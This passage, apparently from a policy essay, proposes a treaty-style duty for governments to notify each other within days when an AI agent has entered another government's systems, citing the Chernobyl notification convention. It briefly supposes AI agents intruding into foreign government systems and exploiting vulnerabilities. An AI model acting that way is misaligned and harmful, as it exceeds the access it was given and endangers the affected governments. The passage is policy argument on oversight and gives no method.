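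A duty to warn would require less of both countries than any of the proposed institutions. Governments adopted a convention on notifying each other of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, years before they agreed on a convention about reactor safety. A similar agreement could require a government that learns an AI agent has entered another government's systems to tell that government within a few days. Governments would first have to make their own developers report such intrusions, which California's law doesn't clearly require when nobody is hurt. The United States and China would still make every decision about testing, but Australia could at least fix the vulnerability before another agent found it.
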